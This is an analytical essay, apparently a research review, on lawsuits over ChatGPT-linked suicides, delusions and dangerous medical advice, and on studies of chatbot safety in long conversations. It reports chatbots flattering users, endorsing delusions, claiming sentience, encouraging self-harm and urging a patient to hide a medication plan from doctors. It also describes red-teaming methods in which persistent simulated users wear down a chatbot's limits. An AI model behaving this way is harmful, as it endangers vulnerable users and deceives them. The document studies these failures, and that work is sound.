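Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025, four over deaths by suicide and three over psychological injuries. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' summary, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). An upgrade changes the model in every conversation, including short ones, so their claim is mainly about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o and only indirectly about what happens late in a chat. The plaintiffs in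 all seven suits blame the same design features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, constant encouragement to continue, and round-the-clock availability.

The public summary of these suits comes from the motion to coordinate them, which is attached to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors. The post warns that the motion is "a partisan presentation". The lawyers attribute all five deaths, including Adam Raine's, to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", although the amended Raine complaint describes no delusions in its account of Adam's conversations. They also give two different ages for Joshua Enneking, another of the five who died. The lawyers wrote the motion to persuade a judge that the cases were alike, so it is a poor basis for working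 out how they differ.

The Soelberg case centers on delusions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. A suit brought for his mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", as quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Another suit, involving his own estate, alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him.

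The talk of divine purpose may resemble the spiritual turn in the Claude conversations, but the quoted phrases don't show whether Soelberg or ChatGPT introduced the idea. If Soelberg did and ChatGPT agreed with him, the failure was sycophancy. It would be thematic drift only if ChatGPT had moved the conversation there itself. The distinction is clearer in a July 2026 suit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them.

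The April 2025 shooting at Florida State University killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused gunman, or that OpenAI never properly designed it to recognise the threat. OpenAI has asked a federal court to throw out a suit over the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defence may be harder to make in future cases, since OpenAI has reported progress in detecting danger spread over many messages.

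In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over advice that they say led her to stop taking her medication. They allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan for stopping without a doctor's approval and urged her to keep it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that the Model Spec gives users no way to override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. The Raine family makes a similar comparison with copyright. Both families want a limit that holds regardless of the conversation.

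### Habib and the claim of thematic drift

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, and his parents sued OpenAI in October. His case comes closest to thematic drift. His family says, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), that he had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he decided to read the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, the family alleges, ChatGPT steered him towards Nietzsche, existentialism and nihilism, the view that life has no meaning. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes these conversations as "unprompted".

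If ChatGPT did introduce nihilism to a boy who had asked about Marcus Aurelius, the case fits the definition of thematic drift, though the theme was far darker than cosmic unity. The shift could also have an ordinary explanation, since a curious teenager who reads the Stoics on suffering might ask what other philosophers thought, and Nietzsche would be a reasonable answer. Adam Raine, for example, raised the theme himself when he asked ChatGPT how to categorise his outlook that life was meaningless, and it named absurdism and existential nihilism.

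There is little public evidence of whether the user or the chatbot led these conversations. Mathias's father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that "eudaimonia", the Greek word for a flourishing life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia is a central idea in ancient ethics, so it would come up in almost any long discussion of Stoicism. The count also doesn't show who used the words, how long the sessions were, or whether the idea came up more often over time. A dated transcript showing which side first mentioned each philosopher would be much stronger evidence.

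The family also alleges a failure to act on danger signs, saying that on 30 March Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before he died. They also allege that on his last night ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after his death. Scheduling a post is an ordinary request on its own, so this would be a failure to detect risk.

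This case is also worth watching because it probably involves a newer model than GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from its consumer app on 13 February 2026. The conversations took place in late February, March and April, after OpenAI had published its improved results for long conversations. Most of the other suits concern GPT-4o, which the company can describe as discontinued.

The family says that the police found no history of mental illness or family conflict, and that investigators identified prolonged exposure to personalised philosophical discussion as a contributing factor. Even if this account is accurate, the findings have limits, because investigators can rule out some other explanations but cannot observe what Mathias would have done without ChatGPT.

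### Where the litigation stood in December 2026

California allows one judge to manage related suits from different counties before trial. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy approved this for 12 cases against OpenAI, including Raine, Shamblin and the suit on behalf of Suzanne Adams's estate. According to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), OpenAI supported the arrangement, while the Raine family and First County Bank, which represents the Adams estate, opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over, which halted arguments about whether the complaints were legally sound.

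Six months later, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then the litigation also named Microsoft as a defendant. Lawyers expected Habib and other October suits to join the San Francisco proceeding. In two of those suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. The coordinated claims seem to have had no trial date, verdict or ruling on the merits by early December.

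Courts have made narrower decisions in other cases. In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The man's former girlfriend had alleged that ChatGPT was fuelling his delusions about her. The same month, OpenAI failed to stop the Soelberg family's separate suit. Decisions like these keep a situation from getting worse or allow a case to continue, but they don't establish that ChatGPT caused the harm.

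State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that harmful products were safe. The harms they cite include encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, as well as dangerous medical advice. The states also object to the collection of children's data and allege that flattery and imitation of human emotion are ways to build dependence.

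States that accuse a company of misleading consumers avoid some of the hardest questions in the families' cases, because they can concentrate on what the company said and what it knew. Evidence that safeguards weaken in long conversations could matter a great deal to that argument, whatever causes the weakening.

The states want remedies that go well beyond long chats. The eight seek financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they align with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November. Oregon filed its own suit in November. California's suit, also covered that month in tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė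 teisme*, concerns experimental agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so it has little bearing on vulnerable users in conversation. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for not reporting a school attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, another allegation of missed signs.

### What a complaint cannot establish about cause

The Raine family has to persuade a jury that a defect in ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. The jury could find for the family without determining why ChatGPT replied as it did, which is what anyone deciding how to train a model needs to know. Under strict liability, for instance, it may be enough that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, whether the cause was a loosened rule, a flattering model or a persona that drifted.

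Legal incentives influence which explanation each side prefers. The Raine family seeks punitive damages, which depend on showing conscious disregard for users' safety. A deliberate decision to loosen a rule supports that claim much better than an unintended engineering weakness does. OpenAI has a stronger defense if the explanation involves misuse or a user's earlier illness. Any of these accounts could be true, but neither side chose its emphasis by testing the alternatives.

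A rise in self-harm language from 1.6 to 17 percent also doesn't show whether a chatbot made a teenager worse. Suppose he becomes more depressed for unrelated reasons, sleeps less, spends more hours talking to the chatbot and raises darker subjects. The figures could rise this way even if every reply was as good as the first, and they could look the same if the replies made him worse. Telling the two apart requires a comparison that one person's history doesn't provide, such as with similar users who didn't use the chatbot, or between replies to the same message sent early and late in a conversation.

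Complaints are also weak evidence of how common a failure is, because people who were helped or unaffected don't sue. The Raine lawyers quote Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. That number seems to come from worldwide suicide figures and the share of the population that uses ChatGPT, not from OpenAI's logs. With so many users, some deaths would follow long conversations even if the chatbot had no influence. A growing number of lawsuits is therefore not enough to show that the risk per user is growing, though this doesn't excuse a harmful reply in any particular case.

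If the messages quoted in a complaint are authentic, they show that a deployed chatbot gave certain replies to a particular person. That is enough to disprove any claim that the safeguards reliably prevented such replies. The most useful evidence about why the chatbot gave them may still be inside OpenAI. Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce safety scores broken down by conversation length, records of how the company trained GPT-4o on its changing rules, and any records of what it knew about weakening safeguards before August 2025.

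## What real chat logs and clinical reports show

Researchers can use a whole transcript, unlike the excerpts in a complaint, to count every message, including the uneventful ones, and check when the bad replies came. Since late 2025, a small number of people who say chatbots harmed them have shared their chat histories for this purpose. Researchers at Anthropic have also searched a far larger set of ordinary conversations with Claude.

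### Nineteen users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. In a delusional spiral, a user's false beliefs and the chatbot's agreement reinforce each other. Some participants had answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who feel chatbots have harmed them emotionally. Allan Brooks, whose spiral with ChatGPT drew wide press coverage in 2025, helped connect the researchers with participants.

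People who find a study this way are not a representative sample of chatbot users, or even of people with delusions. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so finding delusions in all 19 users doesn't show how common they are.

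The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read through the logs and wrote 28 codes for behaviours such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then checked every message against the codes. When the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, Gemini matched their majority view 78 percent of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms. They confirmed 13 of the 14 replies it had flagged as claims of sentience, but only 4 of the 13 it had flagged for telling users they were historically or cosmically important.

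Averaged across users, 21 percent of chatbot messages claimed or implied sentience and 29 percent endorsed a delusion. The second figure is less certain because the researchers accepted only 9 of the 12 endorsements they checked.

Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, which two of the researchers confirmed by hand. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10 percent. The 10 percent figure is uncertain because Gemini labelled the replies, and the researchers agreed with only 3 of the 10 such labels they checked. For the 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper gives two rates of encouragement, 33 percent and 17 percent. Only three users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more messages about violence, so these percentages mostly describe how chatbots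 treated a handful of people.

### Ordinary conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such conversations are, using 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One of its measures is "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.

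Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Severe cases made up 0.076 percent, or about one conversation in 1,300. Opus came within one step of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a loose standard because "moderate" counts as a match for "severe". The filter also wrongly removed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations.

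In most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, the distortion grew as the chat went on. Users made larger claims, Claude agreed emphatically, and the users built on its agreement. But when users asked Claude to make decisions for them or judge other people's morals, the severity mostly stayed the same.

This is useful evidence that some failures, but not all, worsen within an ordinary conversation. But Claude inferred the trend from summaries of groups of conversations, without scoring early and late replies separately. The users' claims also escalated, so Claude was often responding to harder messages later in the conversation. The researchers could see only one transcript at a time, so they would also have missed a belief that grew over many short chats.

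### Early and late replies

Moore and colleagues found that claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were more common in longer conversations, and they suggest that safeguards "may degrade in multi-turn settings". They estimated how much longer conversations continued after each type of message than after other messages at the same relative point. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average, and after a claim of sentience by the chatbot, it was over 50 percent longer. This doesn't test whether safeguards weaken, because people who are enjoying a romance keep talking, so the same pattern could appear even if the chatbot were as likely to flirt early in a conversation as late.

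Reading each user's history from beginning to end doesn't settle the matter either, because a bad reply in the tenth month could be due to a new model, a worsening illness or the length of that chat. For 11 of the 19 users, the records include dates and model names, and their histories run from 346 to 1,006 days. All 11 used more than one model, and each user's most-used model accounted for 67 to 96 percent of the messages whose model is known.

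Half of the 4,761 conversations were also short, with 14 messages or fewer (about seven chatbot replies). The longest had 5,067 messages and took place in the first 2 percent of that user's history.

To account for changing models, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had newer models answer the original user messages in 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users. Each model saw the original transcript up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies, and its own answers did not carry forward to later turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 graded the results.

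The main tests used up to 20 messages of history. In a separate test, the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, about 175 of them chatbot replies. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 percent of the time, up from 30.0 percent.

Of the evidence from real logs, this test comes closest to measuring safeguard degradation. The model's replies got worse with a longer history, even though the extra messages gave it more evidence about the user's state. However, the failure rate with a short history was already almost three-quarters of the rate with the longer one.

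The 41.1 percent figure covers only long conversations, since each message counted has 350 messages before it. If the 30.0 percent figure also covers shorter conversations, some of the increase may reflect differences between users.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of bad examples by adjusting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Every 100 additional messages still made delusional replies about 4 percentage points more common and discouragement of harm about 4 points less common. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping users to do harm. The adjustment doesn't account for everything else in the earlier messages, such as a subject that was getting darker.

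Newer models generally did better than those in the original logs, though the improvement wasn't steady. The rate of delusional replies fell from 86 percent in the original transcripts to 16 percent with GPT-5.4. But when the researchers reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies whose model could be identified, its rate was only 50 percent. They had picked stretches where the chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. The drop from 50 to 16 percent is therefore a better estimate of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 than the drop from 86 to 16 percent.

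### Why a delusional conversation keeps going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed the chat logs of 19 users to see whether the user or the chatbot was keeping the delusions going. A language model labelled 28.6 percent of chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion, compared with 15.3 percent of user messages.

The statistical model assumes that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and that this effect fades over time. It estimates how strong the effect is and how quickly it fades in four cases: from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, and from each of them to their own later messages.

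A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies was weaker at first but took about two and a half replies to halve. Only about 6 percent of it would remain after ten replies, but the chatbot usually endorsed the delusion again before then, so the effects accumulated. On average, the chatbot's earlier replies roughly tripled the odds that its next reply would endorse a delusion, while the user's earlier messages raised them by about a quarter.

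This fits the picture of a chatbot extending a document, but some of it has a simpler explanation. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour discussing the user's delusion about faster-than-light travel, many replies in a row will endorse it whether or not the chatbot is staying consistent with its earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they can show only that one thing tends to follow another, because inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical.

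Some researchers call self-consistency a "double-edged sword" because a model that stays consistent with a delusional conversation can prolong the delusion. Training for a stable persona would therefore need to keep a model consistent with its trained character without making it stick to what it said earlier in the conversation.

### Talk of awakening and failures to challenge

In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot said it had emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. One chatbot told a user, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely than usual to claim sentience within the next three messages.

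So most of these logs contain both replies that endorsed delusions and persona drift, at least in what the chatbot claimed to be. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 59,822 replies and claimed sentience in 50,613, so at least 9,209 of the endorsing replies, or 15 percent, made no claim of sentience.

The chatbot also raised themes of awakening or consciousness in 84,430 replies, and at least 24,608 of those, or 29 percent, endorsed no delusion. The true numbers could be much higher, and labelling errors could have made these counts too high or too low.

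The researchers' summaries of each user's case give another view:

| Main themes in the user's case | Users |
|---|---|
| AI sentience, without pseudoscientific theories | 7 |
| Pseudoscientific theories, without AI sentience | 7 |
| Both | 2 |
| Neither | 3 |

One of the users in the second row came to believe they had found a way to see into the future after the chatbot gave a mistaken explanation of some physics. When they decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them. It could have done both while sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant.

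In other cases the chatbot's identity was central, but the user had asked for the change. One user had the chatbot play a character from a screenplay and fell in love with it after it wrote love letters. Another asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations, so the altered persona could be there from the first message without any drift. Persona-stability training might have prevented both cases, but only by teaching the model to resist a change the user wanted.

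In other cases, the chatbot seems to have introduced the theme. One user began by asking for career advice, but the conversations later centred on spiritual life and romance, and eventually the user was planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. The summary is too short to show who first brought up divinity.

In the claude.ai study, one group of severe cases involved users who believed they were prophets, gods or chosen ones, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED". These cases look like sycophancy about a spiritual theme the user introduced, since the description of them does not mention Claude taking on a new identity.

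*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) reports a survey of 185 accounts, 95 from users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Researchers rated delusions as present in 102 of them. In 47 of those 102, the person believed that an AI was conscious, and in 50, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Anywhere from none to all of the 47 could be among the 50. The chatbot may also have validated beliefs in cases where the account doesn't mention it, especially if the account came from a relative who never saw the chat.

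### What clinicians have reported

Chat logs usually lack diagnoses, and Moore and colleagues had no medical records for their participants. Psychiatrists who write clinical reports know the patient's history but may never see the conversation. In a 2026 study of case notes from a large psychiatric service, Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients whose notes indicated that chatbot use may have done harm. A 2025 report by Pierre and colleagues describes one patient with new-onset psychosis associated with AI. Neither team analysed the patients' transcripts, so their reports can't show whether the chatbot's replies got worse over time.

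Clinicians can, however, identify other possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists published cases, some from the press. In one, reported by Caldwell and Ho, a 41-year-old man developed delusions of persecution and grandeur about AI. He had been using AI heavily at work, but he had also been taking anabolic or hormone supplements, was hardly sleeping, and had previously had drug-induced psychosis. In another case, a teenager with schizophrenia attempted suicide after a companion chatbot told her to jump in front of a train. The chatbot was designed to play a character, as in the Garcia case.

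A delusion about AI also isn't necessarily caused by AI. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and radio and television later supplied the content of many delusions. Some psychiatrists think chatbots may be doing the same, and that the illness would have developed anyway. Mehta and colleagues found that a model in which the chatbot could influence the user fit their data much better than one in which it couldn't, which counts against the strongest version of this view. This finding doesn't show how ill any of the 19 would have become without a chatbot.

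It's also unclear how a chatbot should respond to a deluded user. Therapists have found that directly contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a reply that avoids an argument isn't necessarily a failure. Mehta and colleagues studied only replies that endorsed delusions and note that the effects of refusals and corrections still need study.

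## Experiments with simulated users over many turns

Researchers can't ethically put a suicidal person through a long conversation with a chatbot to see whether its replies get worse, but they can have a language model play that person. They can then run the same conversation hundreds of times, change a single message, and grade every reply. These experiments don't show what happens to anyone's health.

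### How the tests work

These experiments usually use three models. One plays the user, following a profile that gives it a situation, a mood and an aim. The chatbot under test sees only the user's messages. A third model, the judge, grades the chatbot's replies against written criteria. The researchers repeat the conversation many times and plot the share of safe replies at each position (the first reply, the second, and so on). If the share falls as the conversation gets longer, the cause may be safeguard degradation.

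Safeguards may also weaken over many turns because of the simulated user. It adapts to the chatbot's replies, so its later messages are often harder to answer safely than its first. Researchers can remove this problem by sending every chatbot the same script, but a scripted user can't react to what the chatbot writes.

Studies also count turns differently, so a test of "20 turns" can contain 10 chatbot replies or 20.

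### One harmful request, repeated

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports the longest of these conversations, using three open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical guidance that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

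Salmani and Lewis measured conversation length by "depth". The opening request is at depth 0 and the chatbot's replies are at odd depths, so depth 11 is its sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. For the short conversations, they had both sides write two versions of every message and followed all the branches, which gave 2,048 complete paths per run. That number doubles with each message, so for the long conversations they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request.

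| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe share began to fall at around the second reply. Averaged over the six rows, it dropped by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, then by another 19 points over the next 45 replies. OpenAI had described a different pattern, in which ChatGPT handles the first mention of suicide correctly but may fail after many messages over a long period.

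The simulated user's messages grew milder while the chatbot's replies got worse. Llama Guard labelled many of the user's early messages unsafe, but after roughly the 15th to 20th reply it labelled about half or more of the user's messages safe. The share of the chatbot's replies labelled safe stayed lower and fell further near the end. If the chatbot had been responding only to the latest message, its replies should have improved as the messages did. Salmani and Lewis think the conversation history is more likely to be responsible, because it still contains the earlier requests and the chatbot's concessions.

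This result is some evidence against the idea that persona drift caused the unsafe replies. Lu and colleagues found that a model's closeness to its Assistant persona depended mostly on the latest user message, so milder messages should have brought some recovery. But they studied different models, and Salmani and Lewis point out that a message can look harmless to a classifier and still pursue the original aim. The milder tone could also be a result of the unsafe replies, since a user who has already received part of what they wanted has less reason to press.

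The design limits what can be concluded from the results. The same model played both the user and the chatbot, so each chatbot faced a different opponent and the table can't rank the models. Salmani and Lewis say they did not intend it to. Ko and Geiping's work on models debating their own copies also suggests that such pairs develop habits that a human partner might interrupt. A single classifier did all the grading, and no human reviewers checked its labels. Another judge might treat a half-refusal or a piece of general medical information differently.

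The third is the lack of a comparison conversation of the same length, in which the user makes the request only after 50 replies about something harmless. Without one, nobody can separate the effect of length from the effect of repeated asking, so Salmani and Lewis describe their result as degradation under persistence and don't claim that length alone caused it.

### Vulnerable users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta on simulated users with five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The researchers combined each vulnerability with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or relying on the chatbot emotionally. They ran each of the 30 combinations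 three times on every chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations. They first released the audit in February 2026, and a later version appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Its instructions were to stay in character and steer towards messages likely to produce a failure, but never to ask directly for help with self-harm, violence or crime. Conversations lasted at most ten replies, with a median of eight. Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations and Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange, from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

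To check the judge, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a second doctor, but the doctors did not agree closely with one another. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty named psychiatry. One of the study's own psychiatrists, who scored a third of the conversations, agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did.

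Across all the conversations, concerning behaviour increased with each reply. It increased faster for users with mania or psychosis than for the other three groups. The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so earlier messages didn't influence its scores. The increase could still come from users' messages becoming more extreme.

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this with two experiments on the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more on the ten-point scale. In one, they rewrote the preceding user message more calmly and had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was much less concerning than a fresh answer to the original message. In the other, they kept the user's message, replaced the bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies then scored about 0.4 points lower, and the difference had not clearly faded after five replies.

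The user's latest message therefore had the stronger effect, as Lu and colleagues found for the persona. But the chatbot's own earlier reply also mattered. This evidence is firmer than the chat logs because the researchers changed that reply and kept everything before it the same. The effect of one reply is small, but a real conversation that has gone wrong may contain dozens of bad replies.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also sorted the conversations into four patterns. Some stayed at low risk, some gradually became worse, and some went wrong after the first reply and stayed that way. In the rest, the chatbot's replies became concerning and then improved, which shows that weakening can reverse within ten replies. The groups are not clearly separated, however. On a standard measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups, the four patterns scored 0.32, compared with 0.31 for three groups.

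Simulated users with the same six aims but no mental health problem received less concerning replies, so tests with healthy users may underestimate the danger to vulnerable ones.

### Time to the first failure

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how long a chatbot converses before its first violation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 filled in the researchers' template to create 50 virtual patients, each with its own criteria for a violation, such as promising that everything will be fine, acting as the patient's therapist, or confirming a harmful belief. The same model played the patients and judged the replies of DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. Each conversation ran for up to 20 replies and stopped at the first violation.

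In one version, the patients followed a script that slowly became more intense. The chatbots crossed a line in 87.3 percent of these conversations, on average at reply 9.21. In the other version, the patients adapted their approach after each answer. The share was about the same, at 88 percent, but the chatbots crossed a line sooner, on average at reply 4.64.

A chatbot that never got any worse would also fail eventually, so these figures alone do not establish that safeguards wear down. With a constant risk of about 10 percent per reply, 87 percent of conversations would contain a violation by the 20th reply, and the first would come at around reply 7 on average. The scripted patients produced violations later than that, as expected if the script became harder. The adaptive patients produced them earlier, which suggests that a chatbot that got through the first few replies without a violation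 was less likely to fail in later ones. The timing seems to depend more on how the patient behaves than on how long the conversation is.

About half of the violations were guarantees, such as telling an anxious person that nothing bad would happen. Approval of self-harm was much rarer. A warm, helpful assistant might make the mistake of giving such a guarantee without leaving its usual character. Cheng and colleagues argue that repeated reassurance gives people with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder short-term relief but makes uncertainty harder for them to tolerate.

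### Searching for the worst conversation

Other researchers have built systems that search for failures. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini both to play clients based on 58 psychological profiles and to judge the replies. It tested eight models as counsellors, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, in conversations of up to ten replies. If a conversation didn't produce a failure, the system revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times.

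The search succeeded between 91 and 99.7 percent of the time, depending on the model. The system kept trying until it found a harmful reply, so these rates don't estimate how often a client would receive one. The threshold was also low, since any reply that scored 2 or more on a five-point severity scale counted as a failure. One example at that level is a counsellor asking a client who keeps losing jobs whether they are really making the effort that employers expect, which is unkind but much less severe than encouraging suicide.

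Lee and colleagues also ran the search without back-and-forth. The success rate fell from 97.8 to 50.4 percent for GPT-3.5, from 91.6 to 14.5 percent for Llama 3.1 and from 98.0 to 16.0 percent for Gemini 2.5. They conclude that many failures emerge only through sustained conversation. But some of the gap must come from longer conversations giving a model more chances to fail. A model that fails 16 percent of the time on a single reply would often fail at least once in ten replies, even if it never got worse.

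*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026), a smaller study, shows more clearly how a chatbot can fail while every reply looks reasonable. It tested three open-source chatbots built for mental health. They offered crisis resources 85 to 92 percent of the time when a user asked directly about suicide in a single message, but all three missed suicidal thoughts that a simulated patient revealed indirectly over several messages.

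The most common failure was what the researchers call a validation spiral. The patient says everything feels hopeless, the chatbot answers that this sounds very hard, and the patient, feeling heard, reveals something worse. By about the 12th to 15th reply, the patient is more hopeless than at the start, and the chatbot is still offering sympathy without suggesting anything that might help. Three mental health practitioners who read such transcripts all found them concerning. Training the chatbot to keep its manner would not help, because its manner does not change during the exchange.

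Chandra and colleagues used small models as both the simulated patient and the judge, and the judge was a smaller model from the same family as one of the chatbots under test. Their search also rewarded the patient for finding failures. The study shows that these spirals can happen and what they look like, but not how common they are.

### Teenagers who push back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) covers the most recent models. Twelve clinicians helped design the evaluation and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 replies with 18 chatbots, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria.

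Without any special instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the criteria that applied. Adding a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first reduced this to 24.9 percent. Both figures overstate the failure rate in a typical conversation, because Mock and colleagues wrote several versions of each scenario and counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version.

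The study's main strength is how it compares these versions. The researchers ran a conversation up to a certain point, such as the chatbot's refusal to diagnose the teenager, and then copied it. In one copy the teenager accepted the refusal, and in another they pushed back. The copies were identical up to that point, so differences in the earlier conversation can't explain the result. Pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.9 points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 points for mental health diagnoses and 9.7 points for medication advice. With the age prompt, pushing back still raised the failure rate for mental health diagnoses by 9.9 points.

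This is strong evidence that a user's persistence can weaken a limit, even in a conversation too short for length to matter much. Mock and colleagues didn't publish failure rates by reply number in their main results, so the study can't show whether the same pushback would have a larger effect later in a conversation.

With the age prompt, failures over emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent. Apparently, an opening sentence can tell a chatbot not to act like a partner or best friend but can't make it detect a teenager's hints.

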